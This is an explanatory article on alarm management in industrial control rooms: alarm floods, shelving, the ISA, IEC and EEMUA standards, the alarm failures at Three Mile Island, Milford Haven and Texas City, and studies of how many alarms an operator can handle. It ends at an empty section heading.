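# Alarm floods, shelving and alarm management standards in industrial control rooms

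## What is an alarm, and when do alarms become a flood?

Alarm management is the work of deciding what an industrial control room should warn its operators about, and how. Refineries, chemical plants and power stations run day and night, mostly under automatic control, while a few people, called board operators, monitor them from consoles. Each operator is responsible for far more measurements than anyone can watch, so the alarm system compares each measurement with a limit and sounds a warning when the measurement crosses it. This works well for a single fault. But when a large machine stops, the system can produce hundreds of warnings within minutes, and the operator has to find the few that matter while the plant is getting worse.

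### One tank, one alarm

In this example, a pump is filling a storage tank 10 metres deep, and the level is rising by 5 centimetres a minute. (The figures are invented, but the steps are typical.) A sensor measures the level and sends it to the control system as an electric current, by convention 4 milliamps for empty and 20 for full. At 6 metres the current is 13.6 milliamps, and the only effect is that a number changes on a screen.

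Engineers have given this measurement a setpoint, say 8.5 metres, at which it triggers an alarm. When the level passes the setpoint, the system annunciates the alarm by sounding a horn, flashing a symbol and adding a line to a list with the time, the priority and the name of the tank. When the operator presses a button to acknowledge the alarm, the horn stops and the symbol stops flashing, but it stays lit until the level returns to its normal range. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, sets out this convention in its definitions.

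Acknowledging an alarm means only that the operator has seen it. The tank is still filling, and the operator now has to work out why (a wrong valve open, a blocked outlet, perhaps a faulty sensor) and then act, such as by stopping the pump or radioing a colleague to close the inlet. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the international standard on the subject, divides the operator's part into detecting, diagnosing and responding. Once the level drops far enough, usually a little below the setpoint, the alarm returns to normal and its line leaves the list. Engineers add a margin of perhaps 20 centimetres, called the deadband, so that this alarm clears only below 8.3 metres. Without the margin, ripples on the surface could set off the alarm repeatedly.

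The 8.5-metre setpoint determines how long the operator has to respond. The tank overflows at 10 metres, which IEC calls the consequence threshold. At 5 centimetres a minute, the level takes 30 minutes to rise from the setpoint to the rim. If the inlet valve takes 5 minutes to close, the operator has 25 minutes to act, which is the allowable response time. A setpoint of 9.8 metres would leave 4 minutes before the overflow, less than the valve needs to close, so the alarm would come too late to prevent a spill. A setpoint of 7 metres would leave an hour, but the alarm might also sound during every routine fill, and operators would soon learn to ignore it.

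Many tanks also have a second, independent sensor higher up that shuts the inlet automatically. Engineers call this kind of shutdown a trip, and the equipment that performs it a safety instrumented system. The first edition of the American standard ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (International Society of Automation, 2009), leaves the design of these systems to another standard but covers the alarms they send to the operator. The ordinary alarm comes earlier and gives the operator a chance to act before a trip is needed.

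### What makes it an alarm

A control system produces many messages that look much like the one from the tank. "Pump started" records an event. "Confirm that the next batch may begin" is a routine prompt. A note that a filter will need cleaning this week is known in the trade as an alert, something to look at when there is time. *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide from EEMUA, a British association of equipment users, treats all of these separately from alarms. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) also covers messages for people outside the control room, who may need information that would only distract the operator.

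An alarm is a message that somebody must respond to soon. Under the definition the IChemE Safety Centre uses, it indicates a problem requiring operator action, typically because a measurement has passed its limit on the way to an undesirable or unsafe value. A simple test is to ask what the operator would do on seeing the message, and what would happen if the operator did nothing. If the answer to both is "nothing much", the message belongs in a log. A great many configured alarms fail this test, in large part because of what an alarm costs.

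### From lamps to lists

Until the 1980s, a typical control room had walls of instruments and, above or among them, panels of small windows with lamps behind them. Each window was one alarm, with its own engraved text and its own wire to a switch. Adding an alarm meant paying for the wiring and finding a free window, which often meant removing an old alarm. Windows for the same part of the plant were grouped together, so operators could tell at a glance where the trouble was when a cluster of lamps lit up.

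Plants then adopted the distributed control system (DCS), the computer system that runs a plant and displays its readings and alarms. The measurements are already in the computer, so an engineer can add an alarm at almost no cost by typing in a value and switching it on. One measurement can have separate alarms for high, very high, low and very low values, for changing too fast, and for a lost signal. Some installers set alarms at 20% and 80% of every instrument's range out of habit. Safety reviews added more because a new alarm was the cheapest remedy they could propose for a newly found hazard, and inquiries into operators' mistakes also added some. Meanwhile, a screen of about 17 inches replaced several square yards of panel. It showed alarms as a list, and each new alarm pushed older ones down.

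All this matters most when a single piece of equipment trips, such as the pump that feeds a refinery furnace. The pump's own alarms come first: motor stopped, low pressure, low flow. Low-flow and then very-low-flow alarms follow for each of the furnace's parallel tubes. The furnace shuts off its fuel to protect the tubes, which sets off a flame-out alarm for every burner. The distillation column behind the furnace loses its heat, so temperatures fall on one level after another. Pumps that draw from the column run short of liquid, and the units that take its products start to lose their feed. If 80 measurements leave their normal range and each has a low and a very low alarm, the alarm list grows by 160 lines. Over ten minutes, that is one line about every four seconds.

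The 160 messages may all be accurate, since the flow really is low at those points. But the operator has one problem, a stopped pump, and perhaps two or three useful ways to respond. Most of the messages require no separate action, so they don't qualify as alarms while the pump is down, even though the same low-flow messages are useful during normal operation.

Computers are only partly to blame for alarm floods. Lamp panels could also flood operators with alarms, as the one at Three Mile Island did in 1979. A single cause could already set off many alarms before the DCS, and cheap alarms then multiplied that number.

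### Floods, standing alarms and chatter

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. Engineers can't measure this directly, so they count alarms. By the usual convention, which the IChemE Safety Centre adopts from the American standard and the EEMUA guide, a flood begins when more than 10 alarms reach one operator in 10 minutes and ends when the rate drops below 5 in 10 minutes. If successive ten-minute counts are 3, 14, 60, 22, 8, 6 and 4, the flood starts with the 14, continues through the 8 and the 6 because neither is below 5, and ends at the 4. The gap between the two thresholds works like the deadband on the tank and keeps one long upset from being counted as several short ones.

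The figure of 10 alarms in ten minutes is a rule of thumb based on how many alarms a person can handle. Six alarms that an operator has never seen before may be harder to deal with than twelve from a familiar cause. The count also includes repeats of the same alarm. An alarm that goes off every 30 seconds adds 20 to a ten-minute total, so one bad sensor can register as a flood while the plant is running well.

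That sensor would produce a chattering alarm, one that switches on and off repeatedly in a short time. (An alarm that comes and goes quickly without repeating is called fleeting.) Chatter usually points to faulty hardware, or to a measurement close to its setpoint with no deadband or short delay configured. A standing alarm, which many engineers call stale, stays active for a long time, commonly more than 24 hours. An example is a low-level alarm on a tank that has been empty since the spring. Some people, though, call any alarm "standing" for as long as its condition lasts, as the IChemE Safety Centre notes. Standing alarms add little to the alarm rate because each sounded only once, but they fill up the list, and an operator who is used to seeing twenty old alarms there may miss a new one.

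Plants deal with unwanted alarms partly by repairing or removing them and partly by suppression, which means preventing an active alarm from being annunciated. It comes in three kinds:

- Shelving: the operator hides an alarm temporarily, normally with a time limit.
- Suppression by design: logic built into the system hides alarms according to the state of the plant or to other alarms.
- Out of service: staff suppress an alarm under a work procedure, for example while they repair its sensor.

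Suppression goes further than acknowledgement. An acknowledged alarm stays on the list until the condition clears, but a suppressed one can be active without any light, sound or list entry. The alarm rate also leaves out suppressed alarms, because it counts only those the system annunciates. A plant can therefore lower its rate by hiding alarms as well as by fixing their causes. The IChemE Safety Centre includes both shelved alarms and the average alarm rate among the things to monitor, and anyone who sees a good rate would do well to check how many alarms are shelved.

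### Who wrote the rules

The oldest alarm rules cover lamps and horns. ISA set up a committee on instrument alarms in 1955, then published a recommended practice for annunciator panels in 1965 and the standard ISA-18.1 in 1979. The standard defines sequences, which specify when a window flashes, when it turns steady and what each button does. It made panels from different makers behave alike, but it didn't help anyone decide whether a given alarm should exist.

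That question became pressing once alarms were cheap. In 1990 the control-system maker Honeywell brought together a task force of its customers, who soon concluded that bad alarms were part of a larger problem with how operators cope with abnormal plant conditions. This led Honeywell to form the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium in 1994 with BP, Exxon, Shell, Texaco and others, with support from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The consortium supplied data and editing for EEMUA 191, the first widely used alarm guide, which was published in Britain in 1999. NAMUR, a German-based association of chemical and pharmaceutical companies, issued its own recommendations in 2003.

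The same year, by ISA's account, the co-chairs Nicholas Sands and Donald Dunn began rebuilding the old lamp committee with people who had practical experience of alarm management. Six years later the committee had produced ISA-18.2. Its main novelty was the life cycle, a repeating sequence of tasks that includes audits and controlled changes. The sequence starts with an alarm philosophy (the site's own rulebook), continues with choosing, designing and operating the alarms, and returns to earlier steps after monitoring. The idea is that alarm systems deteriorate as plants change, sensors age and people add alarms, so a clean-up doesn't last unless someone follows it up.

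The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes international standards, issued its version as IEC 62682 in late 2014. According to ISA, the IEC text was the starting point for the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, which was meant to contribute to the next IEC edition. The British guide has also moved closer to the IEC standard, and its current edition presents the life cycle under that standard's number. The documents still differ in places, but a plant that follows one already follows most of what is in the others.

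### Guides, standards and the law

EEMUA 191 is a guide that offers advice and worked examples, and a company can use the parts that suit it. ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 are standards, so they contain requirements that a plant must meet to claim conformance, as well as recommendations. IEC 62682, for instance, lists what the records of an alarm review must contain separately from what they should contain. ISA classifies the technical reports that accompany ISA-18.2 as informative only.

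Neither kind of document is law. ISA states in the 2009 edition that process safety requirements set by public authorities take precedence. The standards do acquire legal weight indirectly. In the United States, the process safety rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers who handle highly hazardous chemicals to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". The rule names no alarm standard, but a published consensus standard is the obvious thing for a company to cite and for an inspector to ask about. ISA advertises its alarm standards partly as a help in meeting the rules of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency. ISA is promoting its own product, but the claim is consistent with how the OSHA rule works. Britain's Health and Safety Executive addressed alarms more directly in 2000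 by issuing its own information sheet, *Better Alarm Handling*, and IChemE Safety Centre still recommends the sheet's questions for operators. A company may depart from ISA-18.2 or EEMUA 191, but after an accident it should expect to explain what it did instead.

### Which editions are current

| Document | What it is | Current edition, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISA-18.1 | American standard for annunciator sequences | 2024 |
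| ISA-18.2 | American standard for managing alarm systems | 2016 |
| IEC 62682 | International standard derived from ISA-18.2 | Second, December 2022 |
| EEMUA 191 | British industry guide | Fourth, November 2024 |

The edition in the second row, ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), is ten years old but still appears to be current. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which approves American standards, lists it as "most recent" in its web store. ISA announced in December 2022 that work on the next version would begin in 2023, but no revision appears among the projects it notified to ANSI between April 2023 and July 2025. In June 2026, the 2016 edition was still the one in ISA's catalogue.

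The text dated 17 March 2016 is therefore still the latest ISA has published. Engineers who want a more recent standard can use IEC 62682, which IEC (2022) intends to leave unchanged until 2027.

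## What did the alarms do at Three Mile Island, Milford Haven and Texas City?

Engineers who argue for alarm standards often cite these three accidents. According to the official investigations, operators at Milford Haven missed the alarm that mattered in a flood of others, and this was partly true at Three Mile Island. The Texas City investigation doesn't support this explanation, though people often give it for all three accidents. The operators there had too few working alarms and had seen the main one so often that it no longer worried them.

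### Three Mile Island, 1979

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was running at 97% power on 28 March 1979 when the pumps feeding water to its steam generators stopped. Without that water, the steam generators could not draw enough heat out of the reactor's cooling water, which got hotter and expanded. The pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let some of the cooling water out. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The pressure fell, and the relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open and the reactor kept losing cooling water.

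The panel had a light for this valve, but the light followed the electrical signal sent to the valve. When the signal to close went out, the light changed, and the operators took the valve to be shut. The next two and a half hours went roughly like this:

- 4:00 a.m.: The pumps stop. More than 100 alarms go off within minutes.
- 4:02: Two large emergency pumps start automatically and push about 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor.
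- 4:05: An operator turns one pump off and cuts the other to less than 100 gallons a minute, because a level gauge suggests that the system is getting too full.
- 4:11: An alarm signals high water in the sump of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor.
- 5:14: The main coolant pumps are shaking badly because they are pumping steam as well as water. Operators stop two of the four, and the other two 27 minutes later.
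- 6:22: Somebody finally closes a backup valve and stops the leak.

By then the top of the core was out of the water, and much of the fuel was badly damaged. In the first 100 minutes the system had lost about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of its capacity.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant alarms and pick out the important ones. The control panel had hundreds of alarms, and some indicators that mattered during the accident were on the back of it. Craig Faust, one of the two operators at the panel when the accident began, later told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognized the danger of too many alarms at the design stage, but nobody resolved it. After an incident in April 1978, an operator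 complained to his superiors about the control room, but the utility changed nothing.

On a lamp panel where one button acknowledges every window, pressing it stops all the flashing, so the operator can no longer tell new alarms from those already seen. Windows whose condition has passed may also go dark, which removes the evidence of what happened first. An operator who doesn't yet understand the fault therefore has a reason to leave the panel flashing, even though the noise makes it harder to think.

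The plant also had a computer printer that kept a second record of the alarms. Operators would naturally have turned to it for the order of events, but it fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed, permanently losing some of the information. With that delay, it might not have printed the 4:11 sump alarm until after 5.

A quieter panel might have helped the operators at Three Mile Island find the leak sooner, but several good clues did reach them. Someone in a neighbouring building telephoned to report more than six feet of water in the containment sump. Edward Frederick, the operator who took the call, checked the figure on the control room computer and got the same answer. He recommended stopping the sump pumps because he didn't know where the water had come from and it might be radioactive. That was a sensible precaution, but he and his colleagues didn't infer that the reactor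 was leaking.

They also knew the temperature of the drain pipe below the relief valve. According to one emergency procedure, 200°F in this pipe meant that the valve was open. But one of the valves had been leaking slightly for months, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, was used to readings of about 198°F, and sometimes just over 200°F, in ordinary operation. He recalled seeing about 230°F on the morning of the accident. Because the pipe often ran hot, he attributed this reading to heat left over from the valve's first opening. The recorded temperature reached 285°F.

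The operators' training also did much harm. They had learned to keep the system from filling completely with water, because that would make the pressure hard to control. Steam bubbles in the reactor were pushing water into the tank where they measured the level, so the gauge reading rose while the reactor emptied. No instrument directly showed that the water was boiling at that pressure and temperature.

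The President's Commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident, but focused mostly on why the operators had acted that way. It listed poor training, confusing procedures, the control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. In one of those incidents, at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open and operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. The consequences were minor because they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was at only 9% power. Nobody passed the lesson on to other utilities. The alarm flood at Three Mile Island was one cause among several. A filter that left only ten alarms on the panel would have helped, but the valve's indicator light and the level gauge would still have misled the operators.

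At Three Mile Island, two valves on the emergency feedwater lines were shut that morning when they should have been open. Each had a panel light showing that it was shut, but a yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and an operator missed both. Nobody opened the valves for eight minutes. The delay added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome.

### Milford Haven, 1994

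The alarm flood at Milford Haven in Wales was much worse. On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery. Lightning started a fire in the crude distillation unit, forcing it to shut down. That unit supplied the neighbouring Pembroke Cracking Company plant, where all the units shut down over the morning except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The staff tried to keep it running.

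At some point during the disturbance, a control valve on the outlet of a process vessel closed, while the control system indicated that it was open. Flammable liquid kept flowing in. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which leads to the flare, a tall burner that disposes of the refinery's waste gas. A drum on the way to the flare catches stray liquid, but far more arrived than it could handle, and its outlet pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and ignited roughly 110 metres away. The explosion, about five hours after the trouble started, also disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn. They lasted until Tuesday evening.

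The figure usually quoted for Milford Haven is 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is 25 a minute, about 25 times the usual threshold for a flood. At that rate an operator can hardly read the messages, let alone work out what caused them, and acknowledging them becomes a job in itself. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a short accident summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the excessive number of alarms among the failures because it made the operators' response less effective.

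Still, the vessel had been filling for hours before those 11 minutes, and for most of that time the operators had a chance to find out why. The displays hindered them at least as much as the alarms did. HSE found that the graphics gave no overview of the process. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the official American report on Texas City, also describes Milford Haven. It adds that the screens showed the unit in small separate sections, and that the instruments for the outlet valve, the level and the flow out of the vessel were all inaccurate. The control system didn't calculate a material balance, and the operators didn't know how to do one themselves.

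A material balance subtracts what leaves a vessel from what enters it to work out how much has stayed inside. If 50 tonnes an hour go in and nothing comes out, the vessel is filling, whatever the level gauge reads. The calculation can expose a faulty instrument because it uses readings from different ones. Those readings can also be wrong, as the outflow reading was at Milford Haven, but a large and persistent mismatch between units would have given someone a reason to investigate.

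HSE recommended displays that give an overview of the process and, where appropriate, summarise the material balance. Its full investigation report of 1997 also asked companies to make safety-critical alarms distinguishable from the rest and to limit the total number of alarms to what an operator can monitor effectively. It also recommended an automatic device that doesn't rely on alarms, such as one that shuts off the feed, to stop a tower overfilling. It makes sense not to leave the last line of defence to an operator who may be facing one message every two or three seconds.

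Other failures had little to do with the control room. The company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences and had maintained its instruments badly, and people kept the unit running when they should have shut it down. Even in this textbook case, the alarm flood only made it harder to escape a bad situation that other failures had created. HSE addressed its lessons to the whole British refining industry, and BP was among the companies that received them.

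### Texas City, 2005

Eleven years later BP had an accident that began in a very similar way. Its Texas City refinery was restarting part of a unit after a month of maintenance. That part included a 170-foot distillation tower that separates raffinate, a liquid made up mostly of petrol-like hydrocarbons, into a lighter and a heavier product. Normally liquid fills only the bottom few feet of the tower. On 23 March 2005 the operators filled it to the top without knowing it. Liquid ran over into the vapour pipe, forced open the relief valves, filled a disposal drum and came out of the drum's stack as a geyser. The resulting cloud exploded at 1:20 p.m. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors working in or near office trailers, and injured 180.

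At Texas City, the control system registered hundreds of alarms at 1:20:04 p.m., the moment of the explosion, and U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigators used this burst to fix its time. In the minutes before the explosion, the system recorded four high-level alarms from the sewers, where some of the escaping liquid had gone. The board named nine underlying conditions that led to the unsafe startup, among them faulty instruments, a poor display, thin staffing and tired operators. It did not name too many alarms, although lists of alarm floods often include Texas City. The alarm problems there involved three particular devices.

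The tower had a transmitter that measured the liquid level within a five-foot span near the bottom and reported it to the control room as a percentage. An alarm on this transmitter was set at 72%, or 7.6 feet of liquid. The night shift began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m., and the alarm sounded at 3:09, as it should. Someone acknowledged it, and filling continued until the transmitter read 99%. The night shift then paused the startup. When the day shift's board operator arrived, he saw that the alarm was on and already acknowledged. It stayed on until the explosion, a little over ten hours after it first sounded.

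Nobody reacted because this alarm was normal during a startup. The board's investigators went through computer records of 19 startups over five years, including the last one. The level had passed the high alarm's setpoint 65 times, and the unit had run for more than 50 hours with the alarm active. The low-level alarm had gone off only nine times. The written procedure called for a level of 50%, but the operators went higher because the level tended to swing wildly during startup. If it fell too far, the flow to the furnace could fail, which would stop the startup and might damage the furnace tubes. The operators knew from experience that too little liquid was dangerous, but too much had never visibly hurt anyone, and their training didn't cover that danger.

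An alarm of this sort also gives the operator very little information after it has sounded. It was on at 8 feet and still on at 158 feet. The reading never fell below 72%, so the alarm never cleared and sounded again. It was accurate the whole time, but it did not show that this startup was different from the other 18.

Managers could have spotted the habit in the computer records, but engineers and supervisors told investigators they hadn't known about the deviations. BP had a program for reporting when units ran outside their limits, but it contained no upper limit for the level in this tower, and nobody had ever switched on its reporting feature. A safety review had cited the level transmitter and its alarm as grounds for concluding that the tower couldn't credibly overfill, but the alarm had become part of the routine in the control room.

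**The reading that fell as the tower filled.** Startup resumed at 9:51 a.m. The board operator understood that he shouldn't send the heavy product to storage, so he kept the outlet valve closed. About 20,000 barrels a day were now flowing in and probably nothing was flowing out. The transmitter, however, showed the level going gently down. The board reconstructed the real levels afterwards:

| Time | Reading | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
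|---|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 99% | 8.95 feet | 13.3 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The transmitter used buoyancy to measure level. A long weight, called the displacer, hangs in the liquid, which pushes up on it more as more of it is submerged. The instrument converts that upward force into a level. This works as long as the surface is somewhere along the displacer and the instrument is set to the right density for the liquid, because a lighter liquid pushes up less.

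At Texas City neither condition held. Once the liquid had covered the displacer completely, another hundred feet on top made no difference to the upward force on it, so the reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its level. As the furnace heated the liquid, it expanded and became less dense, the force weakened, and the reading fell. Technicians had also calibrated the instrument for a denser liquid than the one in the tower, because BP's data sheets gave the wrong density. Even with the displacer fully submerged, the force could therefore be too weak to produce a full-scale reading. A reading stuck at 100% might have warned the board operator that the level had gone off the scale. Instead he saw 97% and falling, and he believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within range.

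It also fell as he expected, since in his experience the level dropped when circulation started and the tower warmed up. He could have checked by comparing the flow in with the flow out, but the two were on different screens, and the control system did not calculate a material balance. After Milford Haven, HSE had recommended that control systems do so. One flow reading wrongly showed more than 4,000 barrels a day leaving through a closed valve, but a comparison would still have shown about 16,000 barrels a day unaccounted for. A glass gauge on the side of the tower, meant for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years.

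The tower's second high-level alarm had its own switch at 7.9 feet, independent of the transmitter. It should have sounded during the night but didn't. Nobody noticed, partly because the operators didn't know its setpoint, which wasn't in the procedure or their training materials. If the day operator had known that the alarm was supposed to sound at about 78%, he would have realized from a reading of 97% with no second alarm that something was broken. Instead, he took the absence of the alarm as confirmation that the level had come down.

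A working switch might not have prevented the overflow, though. The night shift deliberately filled the tower past 7.9 feet, as crews usually did, so the second alarm would have come on during most startups, and people might well have grown used to it too. It would have flatly contradicted the transmitter only once the transmitter's reading dropped below 78%, around 1:04 p.m., ten minutes before the tower overflowed. But a working switch would have removed a false reassurance that the board operator had all morning.

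The drum that received the escaping liquid also had a high-level alarm, which could have made a clearer difference. When the tower's pressure shot up at 1:14 p.m., the board operator started looking for the cause. He announced over the radio that the drum alarm hadn't sounded, and went on treating the problem as trapped gas. But liquid had reached the drum within a minute of the first relief valve opening. The alarm registered only at 1:20:04, among the hundreds that came with the explosion. If it had sounded when the drum began to fill, the operators would have had up to five minutes' warning. Instead, they learned of the overflow by radio and shut off the furnace's fuel just seconds before the blast. They told investigators they had no time to sound the emergency alarm, which could have sent people out of the area.

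Investigators later found corrosion and a hole in this alarm's float. Technicians typically tested such alarms by pushing the float up with a rod. This checks the switch and the wiring but not whether the float rises in liquid, so a float with a hole can pass. The database of critical alarms listed the device under the wrong name, "Cooling Tower Sump Low Level", with no test procedure. The day before the accident, instrument technicians had started checking the unit's critical alarms when a supervisor told them to stop because there was no time. The supervisor then initialled the startup procedure to indicate that the checks were complete.

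### A flood, a disregarded alarm and a failed alarm

After any of these accidents one could say that the alarms didn't help. The reasons differ, however, and so do the remedies.

In an alarm flood, the alarms are on the screen and mostly accurate, but there are too many to read. This is the easiest of the problems to find because an alarm log shows the number of alarms per minute. The solution is to remove or suppress the alarms that nobody needs. Floods have continued since Milford Haven (the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo had one before its fatal fire in 2022), and most alarm management work goes into reducing them.

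Operators can disregard an alarm even when few others are active. Those at Texas City saw the 72% alarm, understood it and did nothing, because doing nothing had worked before. The alarm had activated 65 times in 19 startups, or between three and four times per startup, which is far too few to concern anyone monitoring alarm rates. Finding such an alarm requires checking how long it stays on and what operators do when it sounds. If they do nothing, either the practice or the alarm needs to change. The Texas City crews needed a safe way to start up without losing the level, and an alarm set at a height they never reached on purpose, with a response they had practised.

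An alarm that fails to sound does not appear in the log, and it slightly lowers the recorded alarm rate. Only a test that raises real liquid or a real equivalent, not just the float, will find the fault, unless an operator notices that the alarm hasn't sounded when it should have. Both silent alarms at Texas City did more damage than missing alarms would have done, because the board operator knew they existed and drew conclusions from their silence.

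Trying to fix one of these problems can make another worse. An engineer who wanted fewer alarms during startups at Texas City, and had only the alarm log to go by, might have set the 72% alarm to be suppressed automatically and removed the second switch, which sat about four inches higher. Suppression would have hidden the only high-level alarm on the tower that still worked. It would have seemed justified because the alarm came on in almost every startup, stayed on for hours, and had never led to any action or recorded harm. The second switch appeared to duplicate that alarm, but removing it would have left the tower with no high-level alarm independent of the faulty transmitter.

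## How many alarms can one operator handle, and do plants keep within the limits?

Two limits come up in almost every discussion of alarm rates. One operator should get no more than one alarm every ten minutes on average while a plant is running steadily, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. EEMUA published both figures in 1999, and ISA later adopted much the same ones. The evidence for the second limit is weaker than its wide use suggests, and very few plants keep to it.

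### Where the limits came from

After the Milford Haven explosion, HSE paid for a study of alarm systems in chemical and power plants. Matthew Bransby and James Jenkinson visited 15 plants, surveyed 96 control room operators and reviewed the research literature. Their 1998 paper, *Alarming performance*, presents performance data from the survey and describes how some plants had improved their systems. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a guide by a former HSE inspector, the study concluded that Texaco's problems were widespread in industry and preventable.

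Two accounts of the average alarm rate at the time differ, but both put it well above one per ten minutes. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) puts HSE's survey average at about 5 alarms per ten minutes. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) gives an industry average of 2 to 4, citing Bransby and Jenkinson and a later edition of the EEMUA guide.

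The EEMUA guide draws heavily on this study, but a survey of plants and operators can't show at what rate people start to miss things. Emerson, which makes control systems, says the targets in the guide and the later standards come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees. The IChemE Safety Centre explains the limit on the average rate by saying that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the measurement start returning to normal before the next problem arrives. That doesn't explain the limit for upsets, which allows one minute for the same work.

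### A minute per alarm

After the guide was published, people in the industry questioned whether ten alarms in ten minutes was the right figure for an upset. Reising, Downs and Bayn checked it in 2004 for the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium. They used video recordings of operators handling upsets in a realistic training simulator, and noted each action the operators took in response to alarms, how often they took it and how long it lasted. They estimated that an operator takes about 49 seconds on average to handle an alarm.

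An operator can't spend every second on alarms. Earlier research on mental workload by Parks and Bouchek (1989) suggested keeping people busy for no more than 80% of the available time. In ten minutes that leaves 480 seconds, enough for 9.8 alarms at 49 seconds each, or one every 61 seconds. The familiar "minute per alarm" therefore depends mostly on the 2004 videos, with only the 80% limit coming from Parks and Bouchek.

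This agrees closely with a limit that EEMUA had already published, but the calculation is rough. The response needed can range from a glance for a repeat of a known alarm to several minutes and a radio call for an unfamiliar one. EEMUA warns that even fewer than ten alarms may be difficult if several need a complex response. The estimate also assumes the alarm displays of the early 2000s, and it came from a consortium that had helped to produce the EEMUA guide.

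### Tests with students and operators

The Center for Operator Performance, a group of operating companies and control-system suppliers, commissioned Louisiana State University to test the limits more directly. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, had 39 volunteers run a simulated pipeline at rates of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes, once with the alarms listed by time and once with them grouped by priority. Up to 10 alarms, the rate made no difference to how quickly the volunteers responded. At 20 they were much slower, though less so when the display grouped the alarms.

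A 2015 journal article with the same title recommends a limit of one alarm a minute based on these results. This limit is cautious, because the experiment tested no rate between 10 and 20 and the slowdown could begin anywhere from 11 to 19. The volunteers were also students, and each run lasted only ten minutes.

Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators for an hour at a time, at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, and responded significantly more slowly at 30 than at 25. At 30, unanswered alarms began to pile up, as expected, since handling 30 alarms one at a time at 26 seconds each would take 13 minutes. The operators made time for the high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones.

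The second experiment seems to put the limit at about 25, well above EEMUA's ten, but its operators had little to do except answer alarms. David Strobhar of the Center for Operator Performance and Craig Harvey of the university therefore treat the result as an upper limit in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* They also describe the ISA and EEMUA numbers as conservative. During a real upset, an operator also has to adjust valves, answer the radio and work out what went wrong, which may be why the operators in the 2004 videos took about twice as long per alarm.

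The experiments also used different mixes of alarms. The students got equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-priority alarms, while only 5% of the professionals' alarms were high priority. A professional facing 30 alarms therefore had one or two high-priority ones, fewer than the three or four among a student's ten. When the professionals repeated part of the students' test, the two groups did about equally well at 10 alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals were twice as fast at 20, so experience apparently makes little difference until the operator is busy.

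Overall, this work suggests that a trained operator with other duties can probably still cope with ten alarms in ten minutes, but none of it shows a sharp drop in performance at that rate. A plant with simple alarms and a good display might safely allow 15, and one where each alarm requires a difficult diagnosis might need to stay well below ten.

An alarm count also doesn't distinguish useful alarms from useless ones. To compensate for this, the EEMUA guide includes a questionnaire from the HSE study, in which operators put each alarm into one of five categories from "action" to "nuisance". Bransby and Jenkinson had called the weights used to calculate the overall score "fairly arbitrary". EEMUA's 1999 edition suggested a target score but left out that caveat, and the 2013 edition also dropped a warning that the target was based on experience, not theory.

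Atkinson tested the questionnaire by having 13 operators rate the same 28 alarms in a simulator and six operators rate another set of 23. Agreement was 0.18 in the first group and 0.20 in the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions. If trained operators in the same situation disagree this much about which alarms are useful, a plant can't rely on the score to show that its alarms are good. The alarm rate is less informative, but two people counting the same log will get the same answer.

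### The targets

The ISA figures below apply to one operator's console, over at least 30 days.

| Measure | ISA-18.2 | EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | About 1 in 10 minutes, at most about 2 | Under 1 in 10 minutes; 1 to 2 is "manageable" |
| Share of time in flood | Less than about 1% | None listed by the IChemE Safety Centre |
| Peak rate | No more than 10 in any 10 minutes | Fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes after a major upset |
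| Standing alarms | Fewer than 5 | Fewer than 10 |
| Priority mix | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | The same |

In comparing the two documents, the IChemE Safety Centre gives EEMUA's peak limit as 20 alarms in ten minutes. The difference may come from EEMUA's scale for upsets, which rates 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with". Above 100, EEMUA expects operators to stop using the alarm system.

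The priority mix applies to the alarms that actually sound. If far more than 5% of them are high priority, the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that either the plant is grossly unsafe or the priorities were assigned wrongly.

### What plants achieve

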